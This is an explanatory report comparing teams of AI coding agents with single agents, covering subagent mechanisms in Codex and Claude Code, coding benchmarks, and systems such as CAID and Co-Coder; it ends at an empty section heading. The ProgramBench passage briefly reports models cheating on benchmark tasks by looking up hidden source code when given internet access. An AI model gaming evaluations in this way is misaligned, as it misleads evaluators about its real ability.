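# Teams of AI coding agents compared with one agent working alone

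## What does it mean to split a coding task among several AI agents?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software using tools such as a file editor and a command line. It writes some code, runs it, reads the output and tries again. Products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code let one agent start others, give each of them a part of the program and combine the results. Such a group is called a team, and it can cost several times as much as one agent. A user of either product can start a team with one sentence. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) points out that the user pays the extra cost whether or not the program gets better.

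### One agent at work

An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model can only read and write text. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, runs the commands it requests and returns the results. The model's work is measured and billed in tokens, which are the words or pieces of words it reads and writes.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a tool request or a final message. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

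Suppose the job is a small command-line tool for files of DNA sequences. It needs three commands: `count` prints how many sequences a file holds, `reverse` prints each one backwards, and `sample` picks a few at random. The model's first reply is a request to list the folder, which holds a description and an example file. In its next reply, it writes a file reader and the `count` command. It then runs `count` on the example, which contains three sequences, and gets 4 because the file reader treated a blank last line as a sequence. That wrong answer is now part of the conversation. The next reply corrects the file reader, and the one after that runs the command again and gets 3. Work on `reverse` and `sample` goes the same way. After perhaps twenty steps, the model replies that the tool is finished, and the run ends. This is a single-agent loop, and its natural stop is the point at which the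 agent declares the task complete.

The agent may be wrong about that. Researchers usually grade the finished program with hidden tests, which the agent cannot see. A hidden test might run `count` on an empty file or request more sequences from `sample` than the file holds. If the agent never tried those cases, nothing in the loop would have made it keep working.

A model's context is the text available to it at a given step, including the instructions, the conversation so far and the files it has read. The context grows with every step, and every model has a limit on its length. In *Subagents*, the software developer Willison puts the usual limit at about 1,000,000 tokens and says that models often do better on benchmarks when the context is below 200,000. When a Codex conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version and continues from that.

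### The same program with four agents

With a team, a lead agent receives the task. It writes the file reader itself, since all three commands need it, and then starts three subagents, one for each command. Each subagent gets a message that names the file to write, explains how to call the file reader and describes what the command must do. Each subagent starts with an empty conversation and runs its own loop, so the subagent working on `sample` never sees the trouble with `reverse`. The subagents report back when they finish. The lead agent then builds the whole tool, runs all three commands and fixes any parts that don't fit together.

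The parts often don't fit together. For example, the file reader might return sequences one at a time, while the subagent working on `sample` wrote code that expects a complete list and tested it on a list it made itself. That code passes its own tests, but the combined program crashes. Coupling is the degree to which one part of a program depends on the details of another. Three commands that share one file reader have little coupling, while the parts of a compiler can have a great deal.

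*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real run organized in nearly this way. The coding agent Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. Its lead agent wrote the file reader, the code that passes each command to the right place, and a build script. At 17.5 minutes it assigned 22 commands to 20 subagents, all of which started within 11 seconds. The lead agent then waited for the whole batch to finish, and time ran out before it could join and test the parts.

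Researchers use different names for the agents in a team. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, use "lead" and "workers", while other researchers use "main agent". Some teams have no lead, and all their agents have equal standing.

### Three meanings of "parallel"

People use "running agents in parallel" to mean several things, including dividing one program among agents. Only dividing a program raises the question of whether the pieces will work together.

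Another approach is to run several independent attempts at the same task and keep the best. Every agent builds the entire program, so the attempts repeat work that a team would divide, as Samway and colleagues point out. Choosing the best attempt requires a way to score them all. Running time can serve as the score when the goal is the fastest version of a routine, but an agent that faces hidden tests has no such score. The "teams" in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) are mostly groups of ten agents that post notes to a shared forum, with nobody assigning work. The group's score is that of its best submission. This is closer to ten attempts with shared notes than to one divided program, so the results apply only partly to divided programs.

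In the third meaning, one person runs several agents on unrelated tasks. *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle* (Willison, 2025) describes working with multiple terminal windows open, each with an agent in a different directory. Human attention limits this approach, because somebody has to review what the agents write. Gergely, in *New trend*, found the habit mostly among senior engineers. One programmer, Armin Ronacher, told him that he had cut back because there was a limit to how much he could review.

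### The hopes, and a doubt from human teams

The most obvious reason to split a task is to finish it sooner. If the file reader takes ten minutes to write, each of the three commands takes another ten, and joining the pieces takes five, one agent needs 45 minutes. The team of four needs 25, because it writes the commands at the same time. More subagents would not help, since there are only three commands to hand out. The 25 minutes is the length of the critical path, the longest chain of subtasks that must be done one after another.

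A second hope is that subagents will improve the quality of the work by keeping the main agent's context clean. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a page of the Codex documentation, warns that useful information gets buried under logs and command output, and that performance degrades as a conversation fills up. A subagent can read fifty files and return one paragraph to the main agent. In principle this also saves tokens, though most of the saving disappears in practice. Because the harness sends the whole conversation again at each step, a run of 100 steps that each add 1,000 tokens sends about 5 million tokens, while four runs of 25 steps send 1.3 million. But Bolin explains that the provider can reuse its computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt, which makes the resent text less of a burden, and subagents often have to read the same files as one another. OpenAI's page tells users to expect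 a subagent run to use more tokens than a comparable run with one agent.

Teams might also be able to use cheaper models for the easier parts of a task. OpenAI suggests a smaller model for scanning code or reviewing large files, and a stronger one for ambiguous work with many steps. A subagent can also check code it did not write. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends this because a fresh agent does not inherit the assumptions of the conversation that produced the code.

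These are vendors' recommendations, not measurements, and the vendors qualify them. OpenAI advises starting with tasks that mostly involve reading, because agents that edit code at the same time can create conflicts. Anthropic advises using one conversation for small jobs, steps that depend on each other, and edits to the same file.

Long before AI agents, Frederick Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that a project's cost is proportional to the number of people times the number of months, but its progress is not. People and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a job without communicating, as in picking cotton. In programming, somebody has to teach each newcomer the goals and the plan, and that effort grows in proportion to the number of people. Communication grows faster, because if each part of the work must be coordinated separately with every other part,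 n people have n(n−1)/2 lines of communication. Three people have 3, and sixteen have 120. Each person's share of the work shrinks as the team grows, but the number of lines of communication rises roughly with the square of the team's size, so beyond some point adding another person slows the project down.

Brooks gives an example in which three people are supposed to finish a 12-man-month job in four months, but the first month's work takes them two. Nine man-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them, which uses up three man-months. The five people then have one month to do more than seven man-months of work. Brooks sums this up in Brooks's Law, which he calls an outrageous oversimplification: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

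It is not obvious how far this applies to agents. If subagents report only to a lead agent, five agents have 4 lines of communication and sixteen have 15, but the subtasks still depend on each other as much as before. If `reverse` and `sample` must print sequences in the same format, the lead agent has to notice this and tell both subagents. A new agent is trained by reading, which takes seconds instead of a month, but the team pays for that reading once per subagent. A subagent also knows little beyond what its message contains, and the workers that Samway and colleagues use do not even receive the full task description.

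### The benchmarks

Five sets of automatically graded programming tasks recur in the studies of agent teams. The best known, SWE-bench Verified, consists of small repairs. The agent gets a problem report and the code of an open-source Python project, and has to fix the problem. A fix usually changes a few lines in one place, so there is little to divide, and the benchmark serves mainly as a contrast to longer tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently. The audit found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. The leading models that OpenAI tested could also reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory.

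*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) requires an agent to build a whole Python library. The agent starts with an empty folder and a long written specification of the library's functions and classes. The specification also gives the expected directory structure, so the agent does not have to invent the whole layout. The benchmark grades the result with the original project's tests.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a program's documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but whose source code it cannot read. The agent has to write a program that behaves the same way, in any language. The originals range from a tool of 212 lines to the video converter FFmpeg and the interpreter for the PHP language, with a median of 8,635 lines. An agent made the hidden tests by running each original on many inputs and recording what the program did. The agent being tested has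 no internet access. When Yang and colleagues allowed it, their automated judges flagged three of four models for cheating on 20 to 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the source code. ProgramBench counts a task as solved only if every test passes. Studies of teams usually report the share of tests passed instead, which Yang and colleagues consider meaningful only for relative comparisons, since a single failure can indicate a fundamental flaw.

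*Commit0* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) takes existing Python libraries and removes the bodies of their functions. The agent rewrites them and can run the grading tests as often as it likes, so it doesn't have to judge for itself when the work is complete. The existing files also suggest how to divide the work. Results from Commit0 may not hold for ProgramBench, where the agent has neither the grading tests nor existing files to guide it.

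*LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) builds long tasks from smaller units that depend on one another. The units come from successive changes to real projects, university programming courses, and lines of research in which one paper's code builds on another's. Once a unit passes its tests, those tests still apply, so later work that breaks it counts against the agent. The median task has a chain of dependencies six deep, which limits how much of it agents can do at the same time.

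| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent starts with | Can the agent see the grading tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | A problem report and the project's code | No |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 104 | A specification of about 18,800 tokens on average | No |
| ProgramBench | 200 | Documentation and a reference program | No (median of 770 tests per task) |
| Commit0 | 54 | A specification and files with empty functions | Yes |
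| LoopsBench | 112 | Requirements for a series of dependent units | Yes, but it gets no running score |

### What makes a comparison fair

A team divides the work, but it also nearly always costs more, and a higher score could come from the division of work or the extra spending. Lyu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that token use alone explains 80% of the variation in performance in its multi-agent research system. A fair comparison uses the same model for the team and the single agent, because a better model alone might give the team a higher score. It also reports score, time and cost together. In their study of subagents, Li and colleagues kept the model, prompt, environment and time budget the same and switched only the ability to start subagents on or off, for 354 tasks in three products and 2,124 runs in all. The usual measure of cost is list-price cost, which is the total price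 of the tokens used by every agent in the run, including the lead agent, at the provider's published rates.

Suppose one agent passes 60% of the hidden tests in an hour for $10, and a team passes 65% in 40 minutes for $30. The team did better and finished sooner, but we don't know how one agent would have done with $30. To make such comparisons, Lyu and colleagues score the unfinished program every five minutes, so they can compare the two after equal time or equal spending. One agent often stops on its own with much of the team's budget unspent, so in some runs they tell it to continue each time it stops, until a fixed time limit. Samway and colleagues say that one arrangement dominates another only if it scores at least as well for no more money and is strictly better on one of the two. Neither dominates in this example, and the choice depends on whether five more percentage points and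 twenty fewer minutes are worth the extra $20 to whoever is paying.

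## How do current tools run several agents on one codebase?

Any team of agents needs rules for who does what, where each agent saves its files and who combines their work. Programmers set these rules in advance in the earliest multi-agent systems for building software. In Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, the lead agent now makes many of these decisions while it works.

### Fixed roles

ChatDev, which Qian and colleagues released in 2023, imitated a small software company. Its agents had job titles such as chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester, and they designed, coded and tested the software in that order. At each step, two agents talked until they agreed. For instance, the reviewer commented on the code and the programmer revised it.

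Hong and colleagues released MetaGPT in the same year. Its agents communicated mostly through documents instead of conversation. A product manager agent wrote the requirements, an architect turned them into a list of files and interfaces, and a project manager divided that list into tasks. An engineer then wrote the code, and a fifth agent tested it. Each agent posted its documents to a shared pool and read only the kinds it needed.

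AgentCoder, by Huang and colleagues, was smaller and wrote single functions. One agent wrote the function, and another wrote tests from the task description without seeing the code, so that a misunderstanding in the code would not carry over to the tests. An ordinary script ran the tests and sent the errors back to the first agent.

These systems divided the work by job, and their agents mostly took turns. Any such arrangement has a weakness, according to Li and colleagues, because a developer has to foresee how a task will divide before anyone has started on it. In the DNA tool, for example, the developer may not see that `reverse` and `sample` need the same printing routine until the file reader exists. The newer products leave the division to the lead agent, which can look at the code first.

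### Delegation during the run

Codex subagents became generally available in March 2026. Willison noted that month, in *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*, that they closely resembled the ones in Claude Code. According to OpenAI's documentation from that spring, Codex would start a subagent only when the user explicitly asked. According to the newer documentation, Codex also delegates when a project's standing instructions, kept in a file named AGENTS.md, call for it. ChatGPT Work, a related product, can delegate without being asked, but only at its highest setting.

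A Codex lead starts its subagents one by one and can treat each differently. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, which documents the equivalent feature for developers building their own products on OpenAI's models, lists six actions an agent can take. In the DNA tool, the lead would spawn one subagent for each command and write the build script while they work. It could then wait for a message. If the subagent for `sample` reports that it has finished, but the lead sees that the subagent's code needs a complete list of sequences, the lead can assign a follow-up task, which restarts that subagent with its earlier conversation intact. The lead can also leave a message for a subagent, interrupt one that has gone wrong, or list all the agents and what they are doing.

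According to Shi, who read the Codex source code, the lead agent can continue its own work and take in results as they arrive. But it has to wait for all the requested results before Codex gives its final answer.

Accounts differ on whether a new Codex subagent starts with the lead agent's conversation. Lyu and colleagues describe subagents as starting with an empty conversation, while sugarforever, in *Chapter 12* of an online guide, lists them as starting with a copy of the lead's. According to Shi, the harness can either open a new conversation or branch off from the existing one. With a copy, the lead doesn't have to give a long explanation, but the subagent also gets the clutter that subagents are supposed to avoid.

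Claude Code also has ordinary subagents, which report to the lead agent and can't message one another. In its dynamic workflows, which Anthropic released in late May 2026, the lead agent first writes a short JavaScript program that defines which subagents to start, in what order, and which of them need the results of others. According to Anthropic, separate software then runs this script in the background, so the user can keep talking to the lead agent. For the DNA tool, the script might have one subagent write the file reader, then three subagents write the commands at the same time, and, once all three finish, another subagent build and test the tool.

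The user can request a workflow or turn on ultracode, a setting that lets Claude decide when a task needs one, according to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*. laiso, in *ultracode and Dynamic Workflows*, puts the limit at 16 agents running at once and notes that the model no longer chooses the order of work once the script is running. As in MetaGPT, the procedure is fixed before the subagents start, but here a model has written it for this one task. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes this as Claude writing its own harness. The drawback is that the script can respond to a surprise in the second stage only if the lead planned for it.

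Agent teams, also in Claude Code, have no such script. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* describes a team as a lead, several teammates that are each a full Claude Code session, a shared task list and a mailbox. The lead fills the list and notes which tasks depend on others. Each teammate claims a task that is ready, does it and claims another. Blocked tasks become available once the tasks they depend on are finished. Teammates write to each other directly.

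Without a lock, two teammates could read the task list at the same moment and both claim `reverse`. According to the published notes of dsebastien, a Claude Code user, a file lock prevents this by letting only one agent change the list at a time. The lock covers only the claiming of tasks, so two teammates with different tasks can still edit the same source file. For edits to the same file, Anthropic recommends a single session or ordinary subagents.

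Kimi Code's AgentSwarm is the simplest of these mechanisms. According to Li and colleagues, the lead agent writes one instruction template, fills in a different assignment for each subagent, and starts them all together. It waits until every subagent has returned, then receives a single report with the results in order.

| Mechanism | Who sets the order of work | What the lead does meanwhile | Where messages go |
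|---|---|---|---|
| Codex subagents | The lead, as it goes along | Works or waits | Between any agents |
| Claude Code dynamic workflows | A script that the lead writes first | Stays free to talk to the user | Results return to the script |
| Claude Code agent teams | Teammates, by claiming tasks from a list | Coordinates | Between any agents |
| Kimi Code AgentSwarm | The lead, in one batch | Waits for the whole batch | Results return to the lead |

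### Waiting and talking

Having the lead wait for a whole batch of subagents is easy to program, and it prevents the lead from changing a file that a subagent is relying on. But the lead then can't continue until the slowest subagent finishes. In the run that rebuilt seqtk, two of the twenty subagents finished at about 22 and 27 minutes, but the lead couldn't use their work until the other eighteen were done. A lead that keeps working while subagents run can test early pieces as they arrive, though it has to keep track of more at once.

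If all messages go through the lead, one agent knows about every decision and may notice when two conflict. But the lead has to read and relay every message, and details get lost. Agents can avoid this by messaging each other directly, but that brings back the multiplying lines of communication that Brooks warned about. Some researchers have measured how much waiting and messaging help, and this report covers their results later.

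### One folder or several

All the agents in a Codex run work in the same folder. OpenAI says that subagents in its service for developers also share an environment. With a shared folder, the agents' work doesn't have to be combined afterward, and each agent sees the others' changes immediately, including half-finished ones. The subagent for `reverse` might run its tests while the lead is rewriting the file reader, get an error, and spend ten minutes looking for a fault in its own code. If two agents edit one file from copies they read earlier, the second to save may overwrite the first one's changes.

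The alternative relies on git, the program most developers use to record the history of their code. A branch is a series of recorded states, called commits, that develops separately from the main one. A project normally has one working folder, which shows one branch at a time. A git worktree is an extra folder that shares the same history but shows a different branch. With four worktrees, four agents can edit their own copies of the same file without seeing each other's changes until somebody merges the branches. Claude Code offers worktrees as an option for its subagents, according to sugarforever.

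To merge two branches, git finds their last common commit and works out what each side has changed since then. It automatically combines changes to different parts of a file. If both sides changed the same lines in different ways, git reports a conflict, and a person or an agent has to decide which version to keep.

Git merges files by comparing their text and doesn't check what the code does. The mismatched `sample` command and file reader would merge without a conflict because they are in different files, and the combined program would still crash. Worktrees keep agents from disturbing each other while they work, but somebody still has to test the merged program.

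### One change in CAID

Geng and Neubig (2026) built a system around worktrees and merging called CAID (Centralized Asynchronous Isolated Delegation). Their paper, *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, describes it in enough detail to follow a single change through it. CAID has one lead agent, called the manager, and up to a set number of subagents, called engineers. One of the paper's test cases is minitorch, a small teaching library for neural networks from the Commit0 benchmark. Many of minitorch's tests depend on `autodiff.py`, whose functions are empty at the start.

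The manager first draws up a dependency plan by reading the import statements, which show which files use which others, and checking which files the tests exercise. A file is ready to assign when every file it depends on is finished and merged. If files depend on each other in a circle, the manager assigns them all to one engineer. It also adds empty versions of any missing functions and commits the result to the main branch so that all engineers start from the same state.

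It then assigns `autodiff.py` to an engineer in a structured message that gives the file's path, names the functions to write and explains what they should do. The manager may not write the functions itself.

The engineer works in its own worktree. It writes the functions, runs the tests that use the file, and corrects the code until those tests pass. It may not edit some shared files, such as those that define what a Python package contains, because every engineer would otherwise try to change them. When the tests pass, the engineer commits its work, and the manager tries to merge the branch into the main one. If the branch conflicts with another engineer's changes, the engineer that wrote the new code has to copy the latest main branch into its worktree, resolve the conflict there and submit again.

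Once the merge succeeds, the manager marks the file as finished, checks which other files have become ready and gives the engineer its next assignment without waiting for the other engineers to finish.

The result depends heavily on the manager's choices. In the run where it assigned `autodiff.py` early, the finished library passed 34.3% of the tests. In another run on the same library, the manager kept several engineers busy but never assigned that file, and the library passed 8.7%, less than a single agent's 17.4%.

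### What CAID gained

Geng and Neubig compared CAID with a single agent that used the same model and underlying software. They tested both on 16 libraries from Commit0, where CAID used four engineers, and on 20 tasks from PaperBench, where it used two. Each PaperBench task requires writing the code for a published research paper's experiments, and another language model grades the result.

| Benchmark and model | Single agent | CAID |
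|---|---|---|
| Commit0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1% in 12 min, $1.90 | 59.1% in 26 min, $8.10 |
| Commit0, MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3% in 13 min, $1.60 | 57.0% in 32 min, $4.50 |
| Commit0, GLM 4.7 | 42.9% in 15 min, $2.50 | 46.5% in 23 min, $7.30 |
| PaperBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% in 30 min, $3.30 | 63.3% in 35 min, $6.50 |
| PaperBench, MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5% in 42 min, $1.10 | 36.1% in 51 min, $2.60 |
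| PaperBench, GLM 4.7 | 38.0% in 20 min, $2.80 | 45.4% in 24 min, $4.70 |

CAID scored higher but took longer in all six comparisons, and it cost between 1.7 and 4.3 times as much. Geng and Neubig attribute the slowness partly to merging, which happens one branch at a time and only after tests.

The paper's abstract gives gains of 25.6 points on PaperBench and 14.7 on Commit0. Both figures come from MiniMax 2.5, the model with the lowest single-agent score on each benchmark. On PaperBench, its single agent scored zero on 13 of the 20 papers. Five of those runs ended within two seconds of the one-hour mark, which looks like a time limit, while several CAID runs lasted longer than an hour. The gain of about six points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is probably a better guide to what a capable model gains from CAID, though that model is also well behind those of late 2026.

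CAID also allowed more steps in total, with 50 for the manager and 80 for each engineer, compared with 100 for the single agent. With Claude on Commit0, the single agent used 85 steps on average and CAID used 313. When Geng and Neubig doubled the single agent's limit to 200, its scores hardly changed and some fell, so the step limit alone doesn't explain the gap.

They also tested a version without worktrees, in which the engineers shared one folder and the manager merely told them to keep out of each other's files. With Claude on Commit0, this version scored 56.1%, about halfway between the single agent and full CAID. On PaperBench it scored 55.5%, slightly below the single agent and almost eight points below the version with worktrees. A plausible reason for the difference is that a Commit0 library comes with its files already laid out, which makes it easy to tell engineers to stay apart,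 while on PaperBench the agents have to create the files as they go. These gaps are a few points on 16 Commit0 tasks and 20 PaperBench tasks, and the two minitorch runs were 26 points apart, so the direction of the results is more believable than the exact sizes.

Worktrees don't fix a bad division of work. On simpy, a simulation library, CAID passed 92.1% of the tests with four engineer agents and 44.3% with eight. With eight, the manager had assigned functions in the same file to different engineers.

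Closer checking raised the score but took longer. On eight of the libraries, the team scored 60.2% in 61 minutes when a manager reviewed every engineer's code before merging, and 55.1% in 37 minutes when the engineers checked only their own work.

### Ten ways to organize four agents

CAID is one of many arrangements for a team of agents. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (Ren, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared ten of them on the same ten web applications from a university software engineering course, including a messaging app, an online shop and a live teaching platform. Each team usually had four agents, which shared a folder, received a summary of everyone's progress about every four minutes and could message each other in between. In one run, the four agents opened 52 message threads.

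Each team had up to three rounds. After each round, an automatic grader tested the running application, scored it from 0 to 100 and reported the failures to the team. Three models completed every combination of project and arrangement: DeepSeek v4 Flash, DeepSeek v4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The scores below are averages of each team's best round across these three models and all ten projects.

| Arrangement | How the agents work | Score |
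|---|---|---|
| QA-first | One agent writes acceptance tests before the others write code | 83.3 |
| Rotation | Agents swap roles every round | 83.3 |
| Feature squad | Each agent owns one feature, from the screen to the stored data | 82.5 |
| Pipeline | Architect, server programmer, browser programmer and tester work in turn | 81.9 |
| Manager oversight | A manager that writes no code plans, assigns and approves | 81.6 |
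| Competitive | Two teams build the whole application and the better one counts | 81.5 |
| Swarming | Agents claim tasks from a shared list | 79.3 |
| Adversarial | One agent tries to break what the others build | 77.1 |
| Layer specialists | Two agents write the server side and two the browser side | 76.9 |
| Open-source review | Contributors propose changes and a reviewer has to approve them | 73.5 |

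The averages in Ren and colleagues' study don't support their abstract's conclusion that structured pipelines give the highest quality and that heavy management makes results worse. The pipeline and the manager are 0.3 points apart, and three other arrangements scored higher than both. Most combinations had only one run per model, and the top six span less than two points, so their order could easily change if someone repeated the study. The low score for open-source review is somewhat harder to dismiss, because that arrangement had the lowest average after the final round with both DeepSeek v4 Pro and GLM-5.2, though it came fifth with DeepSeek v4 Flash.

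The choice of arrangement mattered about as much as the choice among these three models. The best arrangement averaged ten points higher than the worst, and the strongest model averaged nine points higher than the weakest.

The effect of an arrangement also varied with the project. Layer specialists had the best score of all, 96.3, on a system for managing user permissions, where the server and browser sides meet at one clear boundary. They had the worst, 57.2, on an asset management system, where a single action such as lending out a laptop has to change the stored data, check permissions and write a log entry, and no agent was responsible for the whole action. Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that the arrangement should suit the project. That is plausible, but each project score is an average of only three runs, and the best of ten noisy scores is likely to be high partly by chance.

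These runs also had a grader that listed every unmet requirement, which a user of Codex or Claude Code ordinarily lacks. Almost 95% of the runs scored higher at the end than after the first round.

The study has no single-agent runs, so it doesn't show whether four agents were better than one. The closest substitute for a single agent is the pipeline, whose agents work almost entirely one at a time, much like those in MetaGPT. It scored 81.9 and took an average of 145 minutes to reach its best round. The feature squad, with all four agents working at once, scored 82.5 and took an average of 131 minutes.

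## How should a program be divided among agents?

A lead can divide a program too finely, as CAID's poor result with eight engineers suggests. Smaller pieces let agents do more of the work at once, but they also leave more dependencies between agents, so the agents have to exchange information or guess.

People who run several agents by hand usually try to divide the program into largely independent pieces. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of how people work with parallel coding agents, 11 of 14 participants split their code and tasks so that no agent would touch another's output. Few large programs can be divided entirely this way, so somebody has to decide which interdependent pieces to give to different agents.

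### A score for each division

Co-Coder, a research system from June 2026, turns this decision into arithmetic. Its developers treat a program as a network. Each file has a work time, and each dependency between two files has a coupling cost, which stands for how much an agent writing one file needs to know about the other. A division P of the files among agents then gets a score, and lower is better:

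T(P) = W(P) + a·C(P)

W(P) is the length of the critical path, which is the time at which the last file is ready. Each agent writes its files one after another and cannot start a file until the files it depends on exist. C(P) is the total coupling of the dependencies between different agents' files, and the constant a converts coupling into time.

In a calculator program with five files, the parser turns typed text such as "2 + 3" into a structure, the evaluator computes the answer from that structure, and the formatter prints it. The evaluator has to handle every structure the parser can produce, so those two files are tightly coupled.

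| File | Work time (minutes) | Depends on (coupling cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | 2 | Nothing |
| Parser | 6 | Constants (1) |
| Evaluator | 6 | Parser (4) |
| Formatter | 5 | Constants (1) |
| Command line | 3 | Evaluator (2), formatter (2) |

Let a = 1, so that each unit of coupling adds one minute. One agent needs 22 minutes, with no coordination. With five agents, the longest chain runs from the constants through the parser and evaluator to the command line and takes 17 minutes. All five dependencies cross between agents, which adds 10 minutes, for a total of 27. If a second agent takes only the formatter, it can start at minute 2 and finish at minute 7, before the formatter is needed for the command line at minute 14. The chain still takes 17 minutes, but only two dependencies cross between agents, which adds 3 minutes, for a total of 20.

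| Division | W | C | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Five agents, one file each | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Two agents, one with the formatter | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Two agents, one with the evaluator and command line | 17 | 6 | 23 |

The division in the last row also uses two agents and finishes the files in 17 minutes, but it does worse than one agent because it separates the evaluator from the parser. A few other divisions tie at 20, and none scores lower.

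The result depends on a. At a = 2, the best two-agent division scores 23, and one agent wins. Below a = 0.5, even five agents beat one. The formula adds up all the exchanges as if they happened one after another, but separate pairs of agents can exchange information at the same time. C(P) is therefore probably a better guide to cost than to time.

Some evidence suggests that coupling adds a lot of work in practice. In *AECP*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined teams whose agents messaged each other freely while building the 104 libraries of NL2Repo-Bench. The teams used 26.8% of their tokens on repeated exploration and another 22.2% on rework caused by incompatible decisions where two parts met. Together these shares make up about half of the tokens, but they are estimates because a language model labeled the steps.

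### The longest chain sets a limit

The calculator takes at least 17 minutes to finish, however many agents work on it, even if communication takes no time. Agents can't start a file in the chain until the one before it is finished, and only the formatter can be written at the same time as other files. The maximum speedup is therefore 22/17, or about 1.3 times. Going faster would require changing the program, for instance by splitting the parser into parts that two agents can write separately.

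Amdahl's law, from parallel computing, describes a similar limit. If a fraction p of the work can be spread evenly over s processors and the rest has to run in sequence, the speedup is at most 1/((1 − p) + p/s). When half of the work is sequential, adding processors can never more than double the speed.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested this law on teams of up to five agents. Each team received twenty small programming tasks, of which 18 were independent in one version, ten formed a chain in a second, and 16 depended on one another in a third. For five agents, the law limits the speedup to about 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times, respectively. Teams gained most in the first version, but their typical speedup was 2.19 times, below the limit. In the third, they used 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent, on average, to finish 1.13 times as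 fast.

The researchers had assigned those tasks in advance. When the agents had to choose tasks for themselves, the median speedup across all three versions fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical team was slower than a single agent. The median number of failed tests during the run rose from 4 to 19. Teams can lose more time by dividing the work badly, or by arguing over it during the run, than they save by working in parallel.

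### How Co-Coder divides a project

Co-Coder plans the whole division before any agent writes code. A model first reads the project's documents and writes an interface blueprint, which lists every file, its purpose, its functions with their parameters, and the other files it depends on. A second model call grades the blueprint from 1 to 10 for completeness, correct dependencies and consistent types. If the average is below 7, the first model revises it, up to three times.

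Co-Coder then estimates the coupling of each pair of dependent files from the names they share. A file gets 2 points for each class, function or constant it defines and 1 point for each type its functions accept as a parameter, excluding Python's built-in types. For example, if the parser defines `Tree` and `parse`, it has 2 points for each. If the evaluator defines `evaluate`, which accepts a `Tree`, it has 2 points for `evaluate` and 1 for `Tree`. Co-Coder compares the two files' points by cosine similarity, which is 0 when the files have no names in common and 1 when their points are in the same proportions. It multiplies the similarity, 0.32 in this example, by 10 to get a coupling cost of 3.2. Dependent files that share no names get a coupling cost of 0.1.

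Next, Co-Coder isolates the hubs. A file is a hub if more than 40% of the other files depend on it, such as a file of shared constants, or if it depends on more than 40% of them, such as a main program that calls everything else. A hub has ties to so many files that no grouping could keep them all together, and if it were not isolated, it would pull unrelated files into one large group.

Co-Coder groups the remaining files with a method called Infomap. Infomap models a walker that moves at random between files, taking strongly coupled routes more often, and groups files among which the walker would stay for a long time. Each group goes to one agent. Co-Coder then takes out files that could run independently, so that they don't have to wait behind others in their group.

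The agents then work from a shared task list ordered by dependency, as in Claude Code's agent teams, so each agent can read the code its file depends on instead of guessing at it. Once the agents have written the project, Co-Coder runs tests and sends each failure back to the agent that owns the faulty file, for up to ten rounds of repair.

These steps are rules of thumb and don't search for the lowest T(P). Applied literally to the calculator, they would isolate both the constants and the command line, since each shares a dependency with two of the other four files. The parser and evaluator would stay together, and the formatter would be alone. With one agent per group, this division scores 17 + 6 = 23, slightly worse than a single agent.

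### Tests on 28 projects

Co-Coder's developers tested it on ten small Python projects from the DevEval benchmark and 18 larger ones from CodeProjectEval. They compared it with Claude Code's agent teams, a single agent that wrote the whole project in whatever order it chose, and a team with one agent per file whose members started together and could message each other. All of them used GPT-5 mini and received the same blueprint. The figures are averages over three runs per project.

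| Arrangement | DevEval | CodeProjectEval |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56.8% in 800 s, $0.25 | 20.1% in 2,756 s, $1.03 |
| One agent per file | 57.7% in 806 s, $0.36 | 23.3% in 1,771 s, $1.65 |
| Claude Code agent teams | 54.1% in 536 s, $0.23 | 16.3% in 680 s, $0.38 |
| Co-Coder | 68.1% in 442 s, $0.18 | 34.1% in 1,315 s, $0.67 |

Co-Coder was 1.81 times as fast as one agent on DevEval and 28% cheaper. On CodeProjectEval it was 2.10 times as fast and 35% cheaper. CAID had been slower and more expensive than one agent.

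On DevEval, a team with one agent per file saved no time over a single agent and cost 44% more, while scoring less than one percentage point higher. Co-Coder's developers blame conflicting interfaces, which forced agents to rewrite code. The team used the same model and blueprint as Co-Coder, so the gap between them comes from how Co-Coder groups and schedules files, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of grouping and scheduling.

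The Claude Code results are a poor guide to how it performs for most users, because the test ran it on GPT-5 mini instead of an Anthropic model. Many of its runs also failed outright. On six of the CodeProjectEval projects, the averages and standard deviations fit one run that passed some tests and two that passed none. On tinydb, a small database, the successful run passed 202 of 204 tests, while Co-Coder averaged 126. On another project, all three runs passed no tests and cost about two cents each. Claude Code's low average time and cost are therefore partly due to runs that stopped early.

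### How much of the gain comes from the division?

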